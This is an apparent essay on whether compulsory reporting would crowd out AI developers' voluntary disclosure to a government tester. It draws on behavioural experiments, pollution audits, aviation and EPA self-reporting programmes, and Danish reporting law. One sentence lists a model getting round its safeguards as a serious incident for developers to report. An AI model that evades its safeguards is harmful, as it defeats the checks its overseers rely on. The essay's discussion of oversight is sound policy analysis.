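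That loss also changes the earlier comparison between a mandate that destroys all candor, which yields *T*, and voluntary agreements, which yield *p*(*T* + *C*). If developers also stop looking for dangers, the mandate yields only *T* − *L*, where *L* is the value of the dangers they would have found and fixed themselves. Suppose *C*, the volunteered information, is worth a twentieth as much as the tests. If voluntary agreements cover nine AI models in ten (*p* = 0.9), the mandate yields less than they do once *L* exceeds 5.5 percent of *T*. If they cover half, that threshold rises to 47.5 percent.

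## Experiments on control, fines and disclosure

An engineer might stop phoning AISI because a new law feels like an accusation, and the economic models leave out this reaction. Economists use the term "crowding out" for people becoming less willing to cooperate once someone requires their cooperation, puts a price on it or polices it. The premise that a mandate would displace candor depends heavily on this effect, and experimenters have spent more than twenty years trying to find out how common it is.

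### Imposing a minimum

The most cited experiment is Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). Two strangers play once, anonymously. The agent gets 120 units of money and can pass any number to the principal, who starts with nothing. Each unit passed is doubled, so an agent who passes 40 leaves both players with 80. Before the agent decides, the principal can either set a minimum of 10 or leave the choice free. A selfish agent would pass 10 with the minimum and nothing without it, so a principal who expects selfishness should always set the minimum.

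Agents passed an average of 23 units when free and 17.5 under the minimum. Of the 72 agents, 57 percent gave less when the principal controlled them, although the rule had only removed their least generous options. The average loss shrank as the minimum rose. Burdin, Halliday and Landini (2018), in *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control*, recalculated it from the original data as about 13 units with a minimum of 5, about 5.5 with a minimum of 10, and 1.3 with a minimum of 20, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A higher minimum presumably annoys people just as much, but it also makes the least generous agents give more. On this evidence, the riskiest AI law would be a token one that signaled distrust of every developer but got very little information from those that had been silent.

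Later experiments have mostly found that some agents resent control, but not that principals lose overall by imposing it. In four repetitions by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2012), 41 to 45 percent of agents gave less under control, but principals who imposed it weren't reliably worse off. Kessler and Leider (2014), in *Procedural Fairness and the Cost of Control*, list other attempts that failed to reproduce the loss. They add that one of these found a gap of 5.3 units, nearly the same as the original, but may have been too small to confirm it, with only 30 agents in each treatment.

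Burdin and colleagues ran their own repetition with 38 agents at the University of Massachusetts. The average fell from 21.2 units to 17.5 under the minimum, and the margin of error on the difference just included zero. The average hides two opposite reactions:

| Reaction to the minimum | Share of agents | Average gift when free | Average gift under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave less | 42% | 36.2 | 18.8 |
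| Gave the same | 21% | 25.1 | 25.1 |
| Gave more | 37% | 1.9 | 11.6 |

The minimum roughly halved what the resentful agents in the first group gave, a loss of about 17 units per agent, and raised what the stingy agents in the last group gave by about 10 units per agent. At those rates, a minimum increases the total given once the stingy outnumber the resentful by about 1.8 to one. So whether a rule backfires depends a good deal on who is subject to it. If the leading AI developers really are candid today, they have the most voluntary disclosure to withdraw. A reporting duty can only increase disclosure from a developer that volunteers nothing.

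These results probably apply less to companies than to individual engineers. The agents were students deciding alone, for small sums, about a pure gift to a stranger they would never deal with again. A developer gets free expert testing from AISI, and its board is unlikely to give that up out of resentment when investors would ask why. The experiment also can't measure how cautious a company's lawyers would be about a new law, which would have nothing to do with hurt feelings. An individual engineer's position seems closer to the students', because nobody pays engineers extra to mention a doubt and nobody would notice if they stopped.

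### Who sets the rule

Falk and Kosfeld also ran a version in which the rules of the game set the minimum instead of the principal. Agents in that version gave clearly more than agents whose principal had imposed the same minimum, so people don't seem to mind the restriction itself.

Burdin and colleagues looked into this with another 53 agents. A neutral third person, paid a fixed fee, decided whether to set the minimum instead of the principal. Only two of the 53 agents gave less under the minimum, and the average rose from 12.9 units without it to 18 with it. Agents under a minimum gave about the same whoever had set it. Without a minimum, they gave 21.2 units if the principal had declined to set one and 12.9 if the third person had. Burdin and colleagues conclude that agents reward a principal's trust more than they punish distrust. This is plausible but not settled, because the difference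 between 21.2 and 12.9 is only just statistically significant.

If it's right, it complicates the arguments of both sides of the AI debate. Burdin and colleagues mention governments as an example of the neutral third party, and a statute comes from a legislature, not AISI, so the resentment might be small. On the other hand, a principal who hands the decision to a third party loses the extra goodwill earned by trusting. But principals earned that goodwill by having a power and not using it. AISI has no such power, so developers can't reward it for holding back, though they may credit the government for not legislating. A tester with a statutory power it rarely used would be more like the trusting principal than AISI is now.

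Kessler and Leider varied the procedure differently, with 464 students at the University of Pennsylvania who played 20 rounds with changing partners. Each pair could first make a non-binding agreement that whoever became the agent would pass 40 units. The minimum was only 4 units. In the one-sided version, one player could impose this minimum on the other. In the mutual version, one player set it before either knew who would be the agent, so it might bind the player who set it. In the consent version, it applied only if both players asked for it.

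Among pairs with such an agreement, principals who imposed the one-sided minimum received 23.6 units on average, against 29.3 for those who didn't. In the mutual version, the average fell from 27.3 to 25, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In the consent version, agents gave 22.2 units when the other player had asked for the minimum and 19.8 when they hadn't. So consent removed the backlash, but it didn't make agents more generous than they were under one-sided control. Among pairs without an agreement, there was no backlash in any version, and the one-sided minimum raised the average.

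This may be the most worrying laboratory result for supporters of an AI mandate. AISI and the leading developers already have informal agreements, and the only combination that backfired in the experiment was a one-sided rule added to an informal agreement. Pairs chose whether to make the agreement, though, so those who did may have been more cooperative to begin with. A law that treats all developers alike would still be one-sided in Kessler and Leider's sense, because it would bind developers but not the tester. To get closer to the mutual version, legislators would have to put duties on AISI as well, such as deadlines for finishing its tests and penalties for leaking what it learns. Because OpenAI has called for mandatory testing, a mandate would be a little closer to a rule that OpenAI had consented to.

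Treating everyone alike seems to help somewhat. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* describes a three-person game in which a principal can limit how much an agent repays an investor. Control had hidden costs even though the principal and agent had the same financial interests, but these costs were smaller when the restriction applied in advance to all agents than when the principal aimed it at one person. That favors a general statute over an order to a single company after a scandal.

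*Enforcement May Crowd Out Voluntary Support for COVID-19 Policies* (2021) reports Katrin Schmelz's survey of 4,799 people in Germany near the end of the first lockdown, when they were living with some mandates and expecting others. She asked how willing they would be to follow various measures if these were voluntary and if the state enforced them. Many were less willing to get vaccinated or use a phone tracing app under enforcement, but very few objected to compulsory masks. People who trusted the government reacted less negatively to enforcement. Survey answers are weaker evidence than behavior, and citizens' decisions about their own bodies and phones have little in common with corporate filings. Still, the pattern suggests that crowding out varies with what a rule demands and who demands it, much as it does in the laboratory.

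### When a fine becomes a price

If a mandate carries penalties, developers will also learn the penalty for concealment. In *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centers closed at four, and when parents came late a teacher had to wait with the children. After four weeks of counting late pickups, the researchers had six randomly chosen centers announce a fine for each child whose parent was ten or more minutes late. The fine was 10 shekels, or about $2.70, compared with a monthly fee of about $380. At the start of week 17, the six centers dropped the fine without explanation.

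Late pickups at those six centers averaged 8 a week before the fine, 16.4 while it was in force and 18.7 in the four weeks after it ended. At the four centers that never had a fine, the average gradually fell from 10 to about 8. The increase built up over a few weeks, perhaps because parents were testing what they could get away with.

Gneezy and Rustichini's first explanation is that the fine gave parents information. The contract had no terms about lateness, so parents didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and the center might even have expelled the child. Parents learned from the fine that the worst that could happen was paying 10 shekels, and they still knew this after the fine was removed. People often give a different explanation, that parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting now felt they were buying a service.

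A developer that hid an alarming result from AISI today would not know the consequences, just as the parents did not before the fine was introduced. Perhaps nothing would happen, or perhaps Parliament would respond with a much harsher law. A statute with a modest schedule of fines would remove that uncertainty, and a company with lawyers would work out the price of concealment faster than the parents worked out the price of lateness. That price might look small beside a launch worth hundreds of millions. This is a reason to avoid small, fixed penalties for concealment, but a much weaker reason to avoid large or open-ended ones. Gneezy and Rustichini thought it easy to imagine that a very large fine would have stopped the lateness.

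Because the effect persisted, legislators should also hesitate to try out a weak law on the assumption that repealing it would restore the earlier norm. Four weeks is a short time, however, to judge whether a norm recovers.

Ten day-care centers are little evidence for so much argument, and other evidence points the other way. In an online survey about a similar situation, respondents said they would be late less often with a fine and would return to their old habits once it ended. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection in a Series of Experiments*, found that drivers, including drivers in Israel, ran far fewer red lights when the fine went up. The two Israeli results are compatible. Drivers already faced a fine, so raising it gave them no new information about whether they could simply pay to run a red light. The red-light fine was also much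 larger, and by 1998 it was 1,000 shekels, a hundred times the day-care fine.

*Fee vs Fine* reports an experiment in which people could take money but faced a penalty, either a fee paid beforehand or a fine of the same size imposed afterward. The fee reduced the total taken, while the fine had no significant effect. Again, the totals combined opposite responses, since some people took more when they faced a penalty and others stopped taking anything.

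A rule that nobody enforces may be worse than either a fine or a fee. Hakimov (2022) describes an experiment in which participants reported private information and could gain by lying. Few lied when the experimenters asked for honesty and promised not to check, or when the experimenters did check. Lying was most common when participants didn't know whether anyone was checking and then went several rounds without a check.

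AI reporting could easily end up like this. If a law required developers to report everything their staff had noticed but nobody followed up, developers would learn within a few launches that nobody checks. Companies that deal with the same tester year after year could learn this more easily than students in a single session. If the tester occasionally asked to see the internal records behind one filing, that would address the problem at modest expense.

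### Silence and clutter

The experiments so far concern generosity, lateness and theft, and only Hakimov's involves reporting. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin have studied disclosure itself. Their first experiment tests the unraveling argument, which holds that people infer bad news when a firm stays silent.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), a sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and can reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for an accurate guess, and the sender earns more for a high one. If everyone reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom assumed, the receiver would treat silence as a 1, and the sender would gain nothing by hiding a 2 or a 3.

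In practice, senders revealed good numbers and withheld bad ones because they expected receivers to be too trusting. On average they were right. Many receivers guessed too high when the sender reported nothing, and they became properly suspicious only when they learned the withheld number after each round.

AISI's staff are professionals who deal repeatedly with a handful of developers, so they should be harder to fool than a student meeting a stranger. But the receivers stopped being fooled because they got feedback, and AISI gets little of it. If a developer keeps quiet about a failed internal test and nothing goes wrong in public, AISI never learns that it had reason to be suspicious. Years of smooth dealings could make its staff more trusting without making them better informed. An article on VoxEU about the experiment concludes that policymakers should help customers interpret silence.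 A government tester could do the equivalent by keeping a standing list of direct questions and noting which ones each developer declined to answer.

The obvious remedy for silence is to require disclosure. Jin, Luca and Martin tried that in *Complex Disclosure* (2022), the laboratory experiment that comes closest to testing minimal compliance. Senders had to report the secret number, this time from 1 to 10, and do so truthfully. They could show the number itself or write it as a string of up to 20 positive and negative numbers that added up to it. The receiver had a minute to work out the number.

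All the senders met their legal duty in full and none lied, but they chose complicated reports more than half the time. This was profitable because receivers made systematic mistakes with those reports. Jin and her coauthors suggest that receivers made these mistakes because some didn't suspect that a complicated report probably meant a bad number, and some were overconfident about their arithmetic.

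Opponents of an AI mandate can reasonably argue that compulsory reports would look like this, true and complete but very hard to use. But they should be compared with the reports in the voluntary experiment, in which the same kind of sender withheld the bad numbers. With more time, a receiver could decode a string of 20 numbers, but more time would not help with numbers that were withheld. AISI's experts have weeks and know the subject, though a developer's lawyers can produce far more than 20 numbers. The law could also limit the clutter by prescribing a format, such as one page listing the three results the developer found most worrying.

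Both experiments gave senders and receivers opposed interests, so nobody wanted to be frank and there was no voluntary candor that a duty could crowd out. Together they provide fairly good evidence of what happens to information that a company would prefer to hide, but not to information that an engineer would have been glad to share, which is mostly what defenders of voluntary testing are talking about.

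### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on real companies under a real mandate comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the high court there had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, and published the results as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

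The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the plants in the treatment group, and the auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones. Audits at the remaining plants continued as before.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, when 59 percent actually did. Suspiciously many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors became about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one. Plants under the new system then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the dirtiest plants accounted for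 most of the reduction.

Both sides of the AI debate can use these findings. The old system shows that a mandate can run for well over a decade with minimal compliance on a large scale, producing almost nothing but forms. But the audits were just as compulsory under the new rules, and the reports became much more truthful, so compulsion can't have been what made them false. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements.

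The Gujarat plants had owners to satisfy and a long history with one regulator, which makes the experiment much closer to the AI case than any student game. The bigger difference is that an inspector can check an auditor's report by measuring a chimney again, but can't go back and measure whether an AI engineer had doubts months earlier. The plants also weren't asked to volunteer anything. The experiment changed the behavior of outside auditors, so it is more relevant to who should test AI models than to what developers will say about them. A private evaluator that a developer picks and pays would be in much the same position as auditors under Gujarat's old system. AISI takes no fee from developers but needs their permission to get in, so it would have a milder form of the same problem if it feared losing access.

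Duflo and her coauthors also tested whether more inspections alone would improve compliance. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), they describe an experiment with 960 plants. The regulator doubled the inspection rate for half of them, choosing the extra visits at random, but compliance improved only slightly.

The random visits turned up fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's usual ones. When officials chose which plants to visit, they concentrated on those they suspected. They visited some of these perhaps ten times a year, but visited half of all plants less than once a year. Using a model fitted to the experimental data, the researchers estimated that an inspection chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as a random one.

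For AI, this counts against a mandate that adds tests and spreads them evenly, such as a fixed set of evaluations for every model above a certain size. It also suggests that hints improve the tests, so a law that made developers less forthcoming could also reduce the value of AISI's own testing. But the size of that loss depends on where the tester's suspicions come from. Gujarat's officials had fairly poor information about which plants were dirty, yet they beat random selection by a wide margin without relying on the plants' own admissions.

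## Records of voluntary reporting in aviation and pollution control

American regulators have invited pilots to report problems voluntarily since 1975, and polluting companies since 1995. Unlike the students in laboratory games, these pilots and companies risked losing licenses or jobs, or paying large fines, and regulators had to decide what to offer them in return for reporting.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

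On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control as they approached Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Investigators found that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and had barely missed the mountain. The United pilots had told their company, which warned its other pilots, but nobody had a way to warn pilots at other airlines.

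The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can fine or ground them, set up a voluntary reporting program the next spring. According to NASA's *ASRS*, the FAA quickly recognized that people would hesitate to trust a program run by an agency that could punish them. It asked NASA, which does aviation research but has no power over pilots, to collect the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, funded mostly by the FAA. In its first quarter it received 1,464 reports and issued 130 bulletins about possible hazards, according to an early summary, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*.

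The FAA, a regulator, accepted a version of the candor argument and let another body collect the reports. But it was acting on a prediction and didn't run the two arrangements side by side, so nobody knows how much it mattered who collected them.

Suppose a pilot climbs 400 feet above an assigned altitude and nothing happens. The pilot reports this to NASA on a form with a strip at the top for a name and contact details. Two analysts read the report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are pilots, retired controllers and retired mechanics, and NASA doesn't let them hold ongoing jobs with the FAA or an airline. If the report describes a hazard, they can send an alert, without identifying details, to whoever could fix it. They may phone the pilot with questions. Then they return the strip as a receipt, delete the name and destroy the original report.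 The FAA says fewer than a fifth of reports end up in the public database.

NASA can't order anyone to fix a problem. When it sent an alert in 2023 about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport replied that the area met the standards, but said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. AISI also relies on persuasion, but repainting an X costs much less than postponing the launch of an AI model.

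### What the pilot gets in return

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out protections for people who file reports. The FAA doesn't ask NASA for the reports and may not use them in enforcement, unless they concern a crime or an accident. The FAA says that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality since NASA took over.

The second protection matters when the FAA learns about the violation in some other way, perhaps from a radar record. It can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if the pilot can prove, normally with the returned strip, that a report went to NASA within 10 days. Three other conditions apply:

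- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot isn't competent to fly.
- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's name attached, so its reporting system is mostly for near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents whether or not anyone admits fault, and the FAA's policy keeps every existing duty to report. The serious AI incidents that the Commons business committee wants developers to report, such as a model getting round its safeguards, could be like either accidents or near misses.

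Pilots benefit from the waiver of penalties only because the FAA can impose them. AISI has no penalties to waive, so a legislature that wanted to copy this arrangement for AI developers would first have to create a penalty and then exempt those who came forward. This complicates the premise that people are candid because sharing is voluntary, since the pilots' reward for sharing depends on compulsory rules.

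American airlines also work under compulsory certification and inspection, and voluntary reporting has grown alongside both for fifty years. This is fairly good evidence that people in an industry can keep reporting voluntarily under compulsory rules. It is weaker evidence about what a new mandate would do, because most of aviation's compulsory rules came before the reporting system, and nobody can compare candor with and without them. Denmark offers a better test because it made the reports themselves compulsory.

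### What the number of reports can and can't measure

By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, compared with about 400 in its early days. In February 2026 it received 8,846, of which airline and air taxi pilots sent 53 percent and mechanics sent 3 percent.

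The number of reports is the number of events multiplied by the share that people report. NASA observes only the number of reports, so these figures can't measure how dangerous flying is or how honest pilots are. The FAA lists several things that affect the share, including whether people have heard of the system and how serious they think the event was. Some people also report mainly to protect themselves, though the FAA thinks this is becoming less common. Nobody checks whether the reports are accurate, except in the alert process. The FAA therefore recommends using the reports to find hazards that deserve a closer look, and advises against using them to work out trends.

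Reports from air traffic controllers made up about 1 percent of those NASA received each year until November 2009, when a separate protected program for controllers began sending NASA copies of its reports. In 2010 and 2011 their share was about 10 percent, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. The increase presumably reflects more reporting rather than a tenfold rise in mistakes.

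NASA's officials also thought the controllers' reports had become more candid and detailed. This evidence is unusual because it concerns what people report and not just how often, though it is the impression of the people who run the system. It also complicates the case for having an independent body receive reports. Most controllers work for the FAA, which is a party to the new program, and for more than thirty years few of them had reported to NASA despite its independence. Protection from their own employer, or a more convenient way to report, may have mattered more to them than independence.

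People with an interest in a reporting program can read either a rise or a fall in reports as good news. When the 2023 ASRS total passed 100,000, NASA called the surge a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* describes a fall in reports from charter operators as an encouraging sign that fixes are working, though the foundation plans to watch for "reporting fatigue". Both interpretations could be right. In 2020 the ASRS total fell by 39 percent, which NASA (2021) attributed to the pandemic's effect on flights.

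The same ambiguity would affect any attempt to judge an AI mandate by counting reports. If developers reported half as many odd results to AISI after a law passed, they might have become more guarded, or they might have trained fewer new models. To tell the difference, AISI would need another record of what happened inside the companies, such as notes from the companies' own safety tests.

### Reporting to the airline

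Airlines run a second program, the Aviation Safety Action Program, in which employees report to their own company. Seventy-three carriers were taking part when the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General published a critical audit of the program, *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009). Each airline signs an agreement with the FAA and usually a union, and a committee with a member from each party decides whether to accept a report and how to respond. The program excludes violations that show "intentional disregard for safety", a phrase the FAA had illustrated with two examples but never defined.

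If an employee's report is the only evidence of an event, the FAA closes the case without action and the airline may not use the report for discipline. If there is other evidence, the FAA sends a warning notice or a letter of correction. The airline can then require extra training, but it still can't punish the employee on the basis of the report.

Some pilots objected even to that and withdrew from their airlines' programs. Delta's left in December 2006, after the airline began giving extra check rides, which are tests of flying skill, to pilots who had submitted reports. The union thought Delta should leave those pilots alone and not even interview them. Pilots at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways later withdrew too. At American, the two sides couldn't agree on when the airline could discipline a pilot for an event it had also learned about independently. Delta's pilots returned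 in January 2009, at the FAA's urging. US Airways had restored its program by the time of the audit, and American was doing so.

These withdrawals are the best support in the aviation record for the fear that candor is easily lost. Nobody had proposed to fine the pilots, and at Delta the prospect of a flying test was enough to end an arrangement both sides had found useful. An AI developer might react similarly if a casual remark to AISI led to another month of testing. But the program was voluntary throughout, so compulsion didn't cause the withdrawals. Pilots objected to what their employers did with the reports, and the regulator asked them to come back. Organized groups also decided on the withdrawals during a labor dispute, and the pilots could still write to NASA.

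The audit arose from a fatal accident in El Paso, Texas, in January 2006. Two pilots ran up an engine at the gate while a contract mechanic looked for an oil leak, and the mechanic was killed. Within 24 hours the pilots asked the committee to accept the accident into the program, and it did. The FAA's member on the committee had once flown for the pilots' airline. When another FAA inspector complained to the inspector general's confidential hotline, the committee member passed a copy of the complaint to the airline and the union.

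The inspector general wanted the FAA to exclude accidents from the program. The FAA replied that employees trusted the program and might be "more accurate and candid" in a report to it than in an interview with federal investigators. The inspector general rejected this, saying that aviation professionals would understand their responsibility to be candid with a federal investigator. But people don't always act on their responsibilities, and the FAA's claim was about how they actually behave. Neither side offered data. The inspector general's better argument was that investigators usually reach an accident within hours and question witnesses at once. The government has less need to offer incentives for candor when it already knows about an event and can investigate it.

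The audit also found that some people thought of the program as an amnesty. In FAA surveys, half the respondents said so in 2005, 16 percent in 2006 and 25 percent in 2007. The 2006 survey had only 12 participants, so 16 percent was about two people. More tellingly, committee members hesitated to recommend corrective action when the report was the only evidence, because they worried that doing so would discourage reporting.

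Very little of what pilots reported reached the government. The records stayed at the airlines, and the FAA got quarterly summaries from its inspectors. One airline collected 310 reports in a quarter, but the summary described only three safety improvements and left out the other reports. Another airline listed missed checklist items as its most serious problem in early 2006 and still had the problem two quarters later. Confidentiality rules kept even the inspector general's auditors from seeing the airlines' data. The FAA agreed to develop a central database, though it argued that it already had ways to look for trends.

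An AI developer could easily end up in the same position. Its engineers might report odd results freely to an internal safety team under a no-blame policy, while AISI received only a quarterly count of those reports. AISI would then know almost nothing about the results, even though the engineers had been candid.

### Southwest Airlines and company disclosure

Under the third program, the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, an airline that discovers it has broken a safety rule can avoid a fine by telling the FAA, as long as the violation was inadvertent and the airline stops it immediately and fixes the cause. This protection is less certain than the pilot's. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* notes that the FAA can refuse it by deciding that the violation calls the company's qualifications into question. The FAA also reads what the company sends, whereas it never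 sees a pilot's report to NASA unless the pilot produces it.

In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 Boeing 737s without required inspections for cracks in the fuselage. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure, and Southwest kept carrying passengers on some of the planes for about another week before checking them. FAA inspectors who objected took the matter to Congress, which held hearings in April 2008. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest later settled for $7.5 million.

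AviationPros' *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58* says Southwest did not escape a penalty because whistleblowers inside the FAA had raised the violation before the company disclosed it. The program requires a company to disclose a violation before the FAA becomes aware of it. Southwest's continued flights also failed to meet the program's requirement that a company stop a violation when it discloses it.

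Southwest told the regulator about the missed inspections. The problem came afterward, when the disclosure gave both the airline and a friendly supervisor a reason to treat the matter as being dealt with. A developer could likewise tell AISI about a dangerous flaw, promise to work on it and release the model on schedule. AISI's staff might then hesitate to criticize the company publicly because it had been open with them.

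A review team that the transportation secretary set up in May 2008 saw a similar danger in repeat disclosures, and recommended that the FAA audit disclosures to make sure no company kept reporting the same problem. The team warned that any willingness to accept repeats "would undermine incentives for compliance." The team and the inspector general's auditors both urged the FAA to analyze the information it was getting, which would also make it easier to spot companies that reported problems instead of fixing them.

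### A pilot's mistake and a company's product

Most reports to NASA's aviation reporting system come from individuals, many of them describing their own mistakes. Supporters of voluntary AI testing who cite aviation usually mean this system, but a developer that reports a flaw in its model is in a very different position.

A pilot who admits a mistake mainly risks a fine, a suspended license and embarrassment. The reporting system can remove nearly all of these risks by waiving the penalty and deleting the pilot's name. For a company, the fine may be the least of the harm. Southwest would have lost money by grounding dozens of planes whether or not the FAA waived its penalty. A developer with a dangerous model faces a delayed launch, a weaker product and perhaps a rival who launches first, and a promise of immunity can't prevent any of these.

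Pilots also have an unusually strong reason to want hazards fixed, because the hazards put their own lives at risk. A developer's staff share the wider risks of AI with everyone else, but their immediate safety doesn't depend on AISI fixing a particular model.

Some pilot reports concern a company's product. From 2014 to 2023, about 23 percent of NASA's alerts were about aircraft systems, avionics or engines. The pilots who reported these problems were using a machine that someone else had made, so they had little reason to protect its reputation. The closest equivalent in AI would be a customer who reports a model's strange behavior to the government. Testers might learn a good deal from such reports, but not about models that the company hasn't released.

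An engineer at an AI developer is somewhere between the pilot and the company. The engineer may have noticed something alarming and have no reason to hide it except fear of losing their job. But anonymity would be harder to provide. NASA can disguise a pilot among thousands who fly similar routes, while perhaps a few dozen people know about an odd result in a particular training run. Removing the engineer's name would offer little protection if the company could work out who knew about the result. NASA raises a related concern about reporting systems inside companies, where employees may hold back and the organization may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad.

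### Companies that confess to the EPA

Pollution control offers better evidence about companies. Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had an Audit Policy that reduces or waives penalties for companies that report their own violations, and gives them a loose assurance that the EPA won't recommend prosecution. A company has to find the violation through its own auditing, disclose it in writing within 21 days and usually correct it within 60. It also has to disclose the violation before the EPA or someone else would probably have found it. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm or may have posed an imminent danger.

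One condition especially relevant to AI is that a company gets no credit for a violation it found through monitoring the law already required. If an AI mandate had a similar rule, a developer would have to report whatever the compulsory tests turned up and could earn leniency only by looking for problems beyond those tests. That would offset some of the incentive to stop looking that Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts under a duty to disclose.

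Few companies have taken up the offer. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003. About 1,500 did so in 2005, when the EPA inspected or evaluated 21,000 facilities and regulated about 1.1 million.

Companies also seem to disclose mostly minor violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big field, small potatoes*, compared self-disclosed violations with those the EPA had found through ordinary enforcement. They concluded that the typical disclosure was relatively minor, and they questioned the EPA's claims of success. Some companies admitted to more serious violations, such as shipping hazardous waste to unauthorized sites, but many had failed to file a form or label a container.

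This roughly matches the economic models' prediction that firms share middling news and withhold the worst. But the policy itself causes part of the pattern, because it offers nothing to a company whose violation has done serious harm. Inspectors also presumably look for serious violations, which would make the disclosed ones seem more trivial by comparison.

A voluntary reporting program also needs people to read the reports. The National Law Review reports that after the EPA moved disclosures to an electronic system, its inspector general recommended national guidance on screening them for signs of crimes or imminent hazards, and measures of whether the system was working.

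Toffel and Short (2008) note in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that earlier research, including their own, found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the Audit Policy if they had recently faced more inspections and enforcement. This suggests that companies volunteer violations partly because they think the regulator might find them, as Kaplow and Shavell assumed. However, other research on companies that used the policy in 1999 and 2000 found no sign that inspections or enforcement increased its use. Neither result suggests that pressure from a regulator makes companies volunteer less.

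### What happened to the companies that confessed

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short examined whether companies that disclosed violations behaved better afterward. They compared each disclosing facility covered by the Clean Air Act with similar facilities that hadn't disclosed. The similar facilities were in the same industry and had the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two years before the disclosure. The matched sample had 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed.

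The study's main measure of behavior was accidental releases of toxic chemicals, from events such as a ruptured tank. Facilities in this part of the study had averaged 1.7 releases a year beforehand. After a facility disclosed, its expected number of releases fell by 20 percent, or about 0.35 a year, relative to the matched facilities.

The improvement came mainly from facilities that were already doing well:

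| Change after disclosure, relative to similar facilities | All disclosers | Clean recent record | Recent violations or enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental releases | −20% | −23% | −7%, possibly chance |
| Inspections | −17% | −23% | No detectable change |

The gap between the two groups in accidental releases is only borderline significant, so it doesn't show that voluntary disclosure has no effect at companies with bad records. In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) report that disclosers as a whole improved both their compliance and their environmental performance.

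None of this proves that disclosing caused the improvement. A plant with a new, more careful manager might disclose old violations and prevent new spills for the same reason, and matching on past records can't rule that out. The data on releases also come from the facilities themselves, which have to file them by law. Without that duty, which covered every facility whether or not it volunteered violations, Toffel and Short could not have checked whether the volunteers had cleaned up. Nobody could do the same study of AI developers in Britain today, because there is no comparable record of the incidents they didn't volunteer.

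Inspections fell even though the EPA hadn't promised this. Officially, an inspection remained at the agency's discretion whether or not a company audited itself. EPA staff disagreed about what a disclosure meant. A former EPA lawyer told the researchers that the agency tended to treat one as a "red flag". One inspector said that a company making a mistake in one area was probably making others, while another said that disclosure would make her less suspicious. Regulators inspected disclosers with clean records less often and other disclosers about as often as before.

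AISI could do something similar without a new law by spending less testing time on developers that had been forthcoming and more on those that hadn't. But a developer's record may be less useful than a chemical plant's. A plant runs much the same equipment from year to year, so its record is a reasonable guide to its risk of another accident, whereas a new frontier model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked. A developer that was open about its last model may not yet know what is wrong with the new one.

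## What changed when reporting became compulsory

Reporting was voluntary for the pilots and polluters in those programs. In August 2001, Denmark made it an offense for aviation workers not to report a safety problem. Cases like this make it possible to compare what people disclosed before and after a law changed.

### Denmark's bargain with its controllers

Danish pilots already filed some reports voluntarily, but the aviation regulator couldn't shield the pilots from prosecution or the press. In 1997 the country's freedom of information law forced the regulator to reveal the reports' contents. Airlines protested, and the accident investigation board stopped passing on extra information. By 1998 the number of reports had halved from its 1996 level, according to Christensen (2007), a director at the regulator, in *Learning from Incidents*.

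Controllers were also keeping quiet about losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, because they feared punishment. In 2000 the chairman of their association described the problem on prime-time television. A parliamentary committee took up the issue, and Parliament unanimously changed the law the following year.

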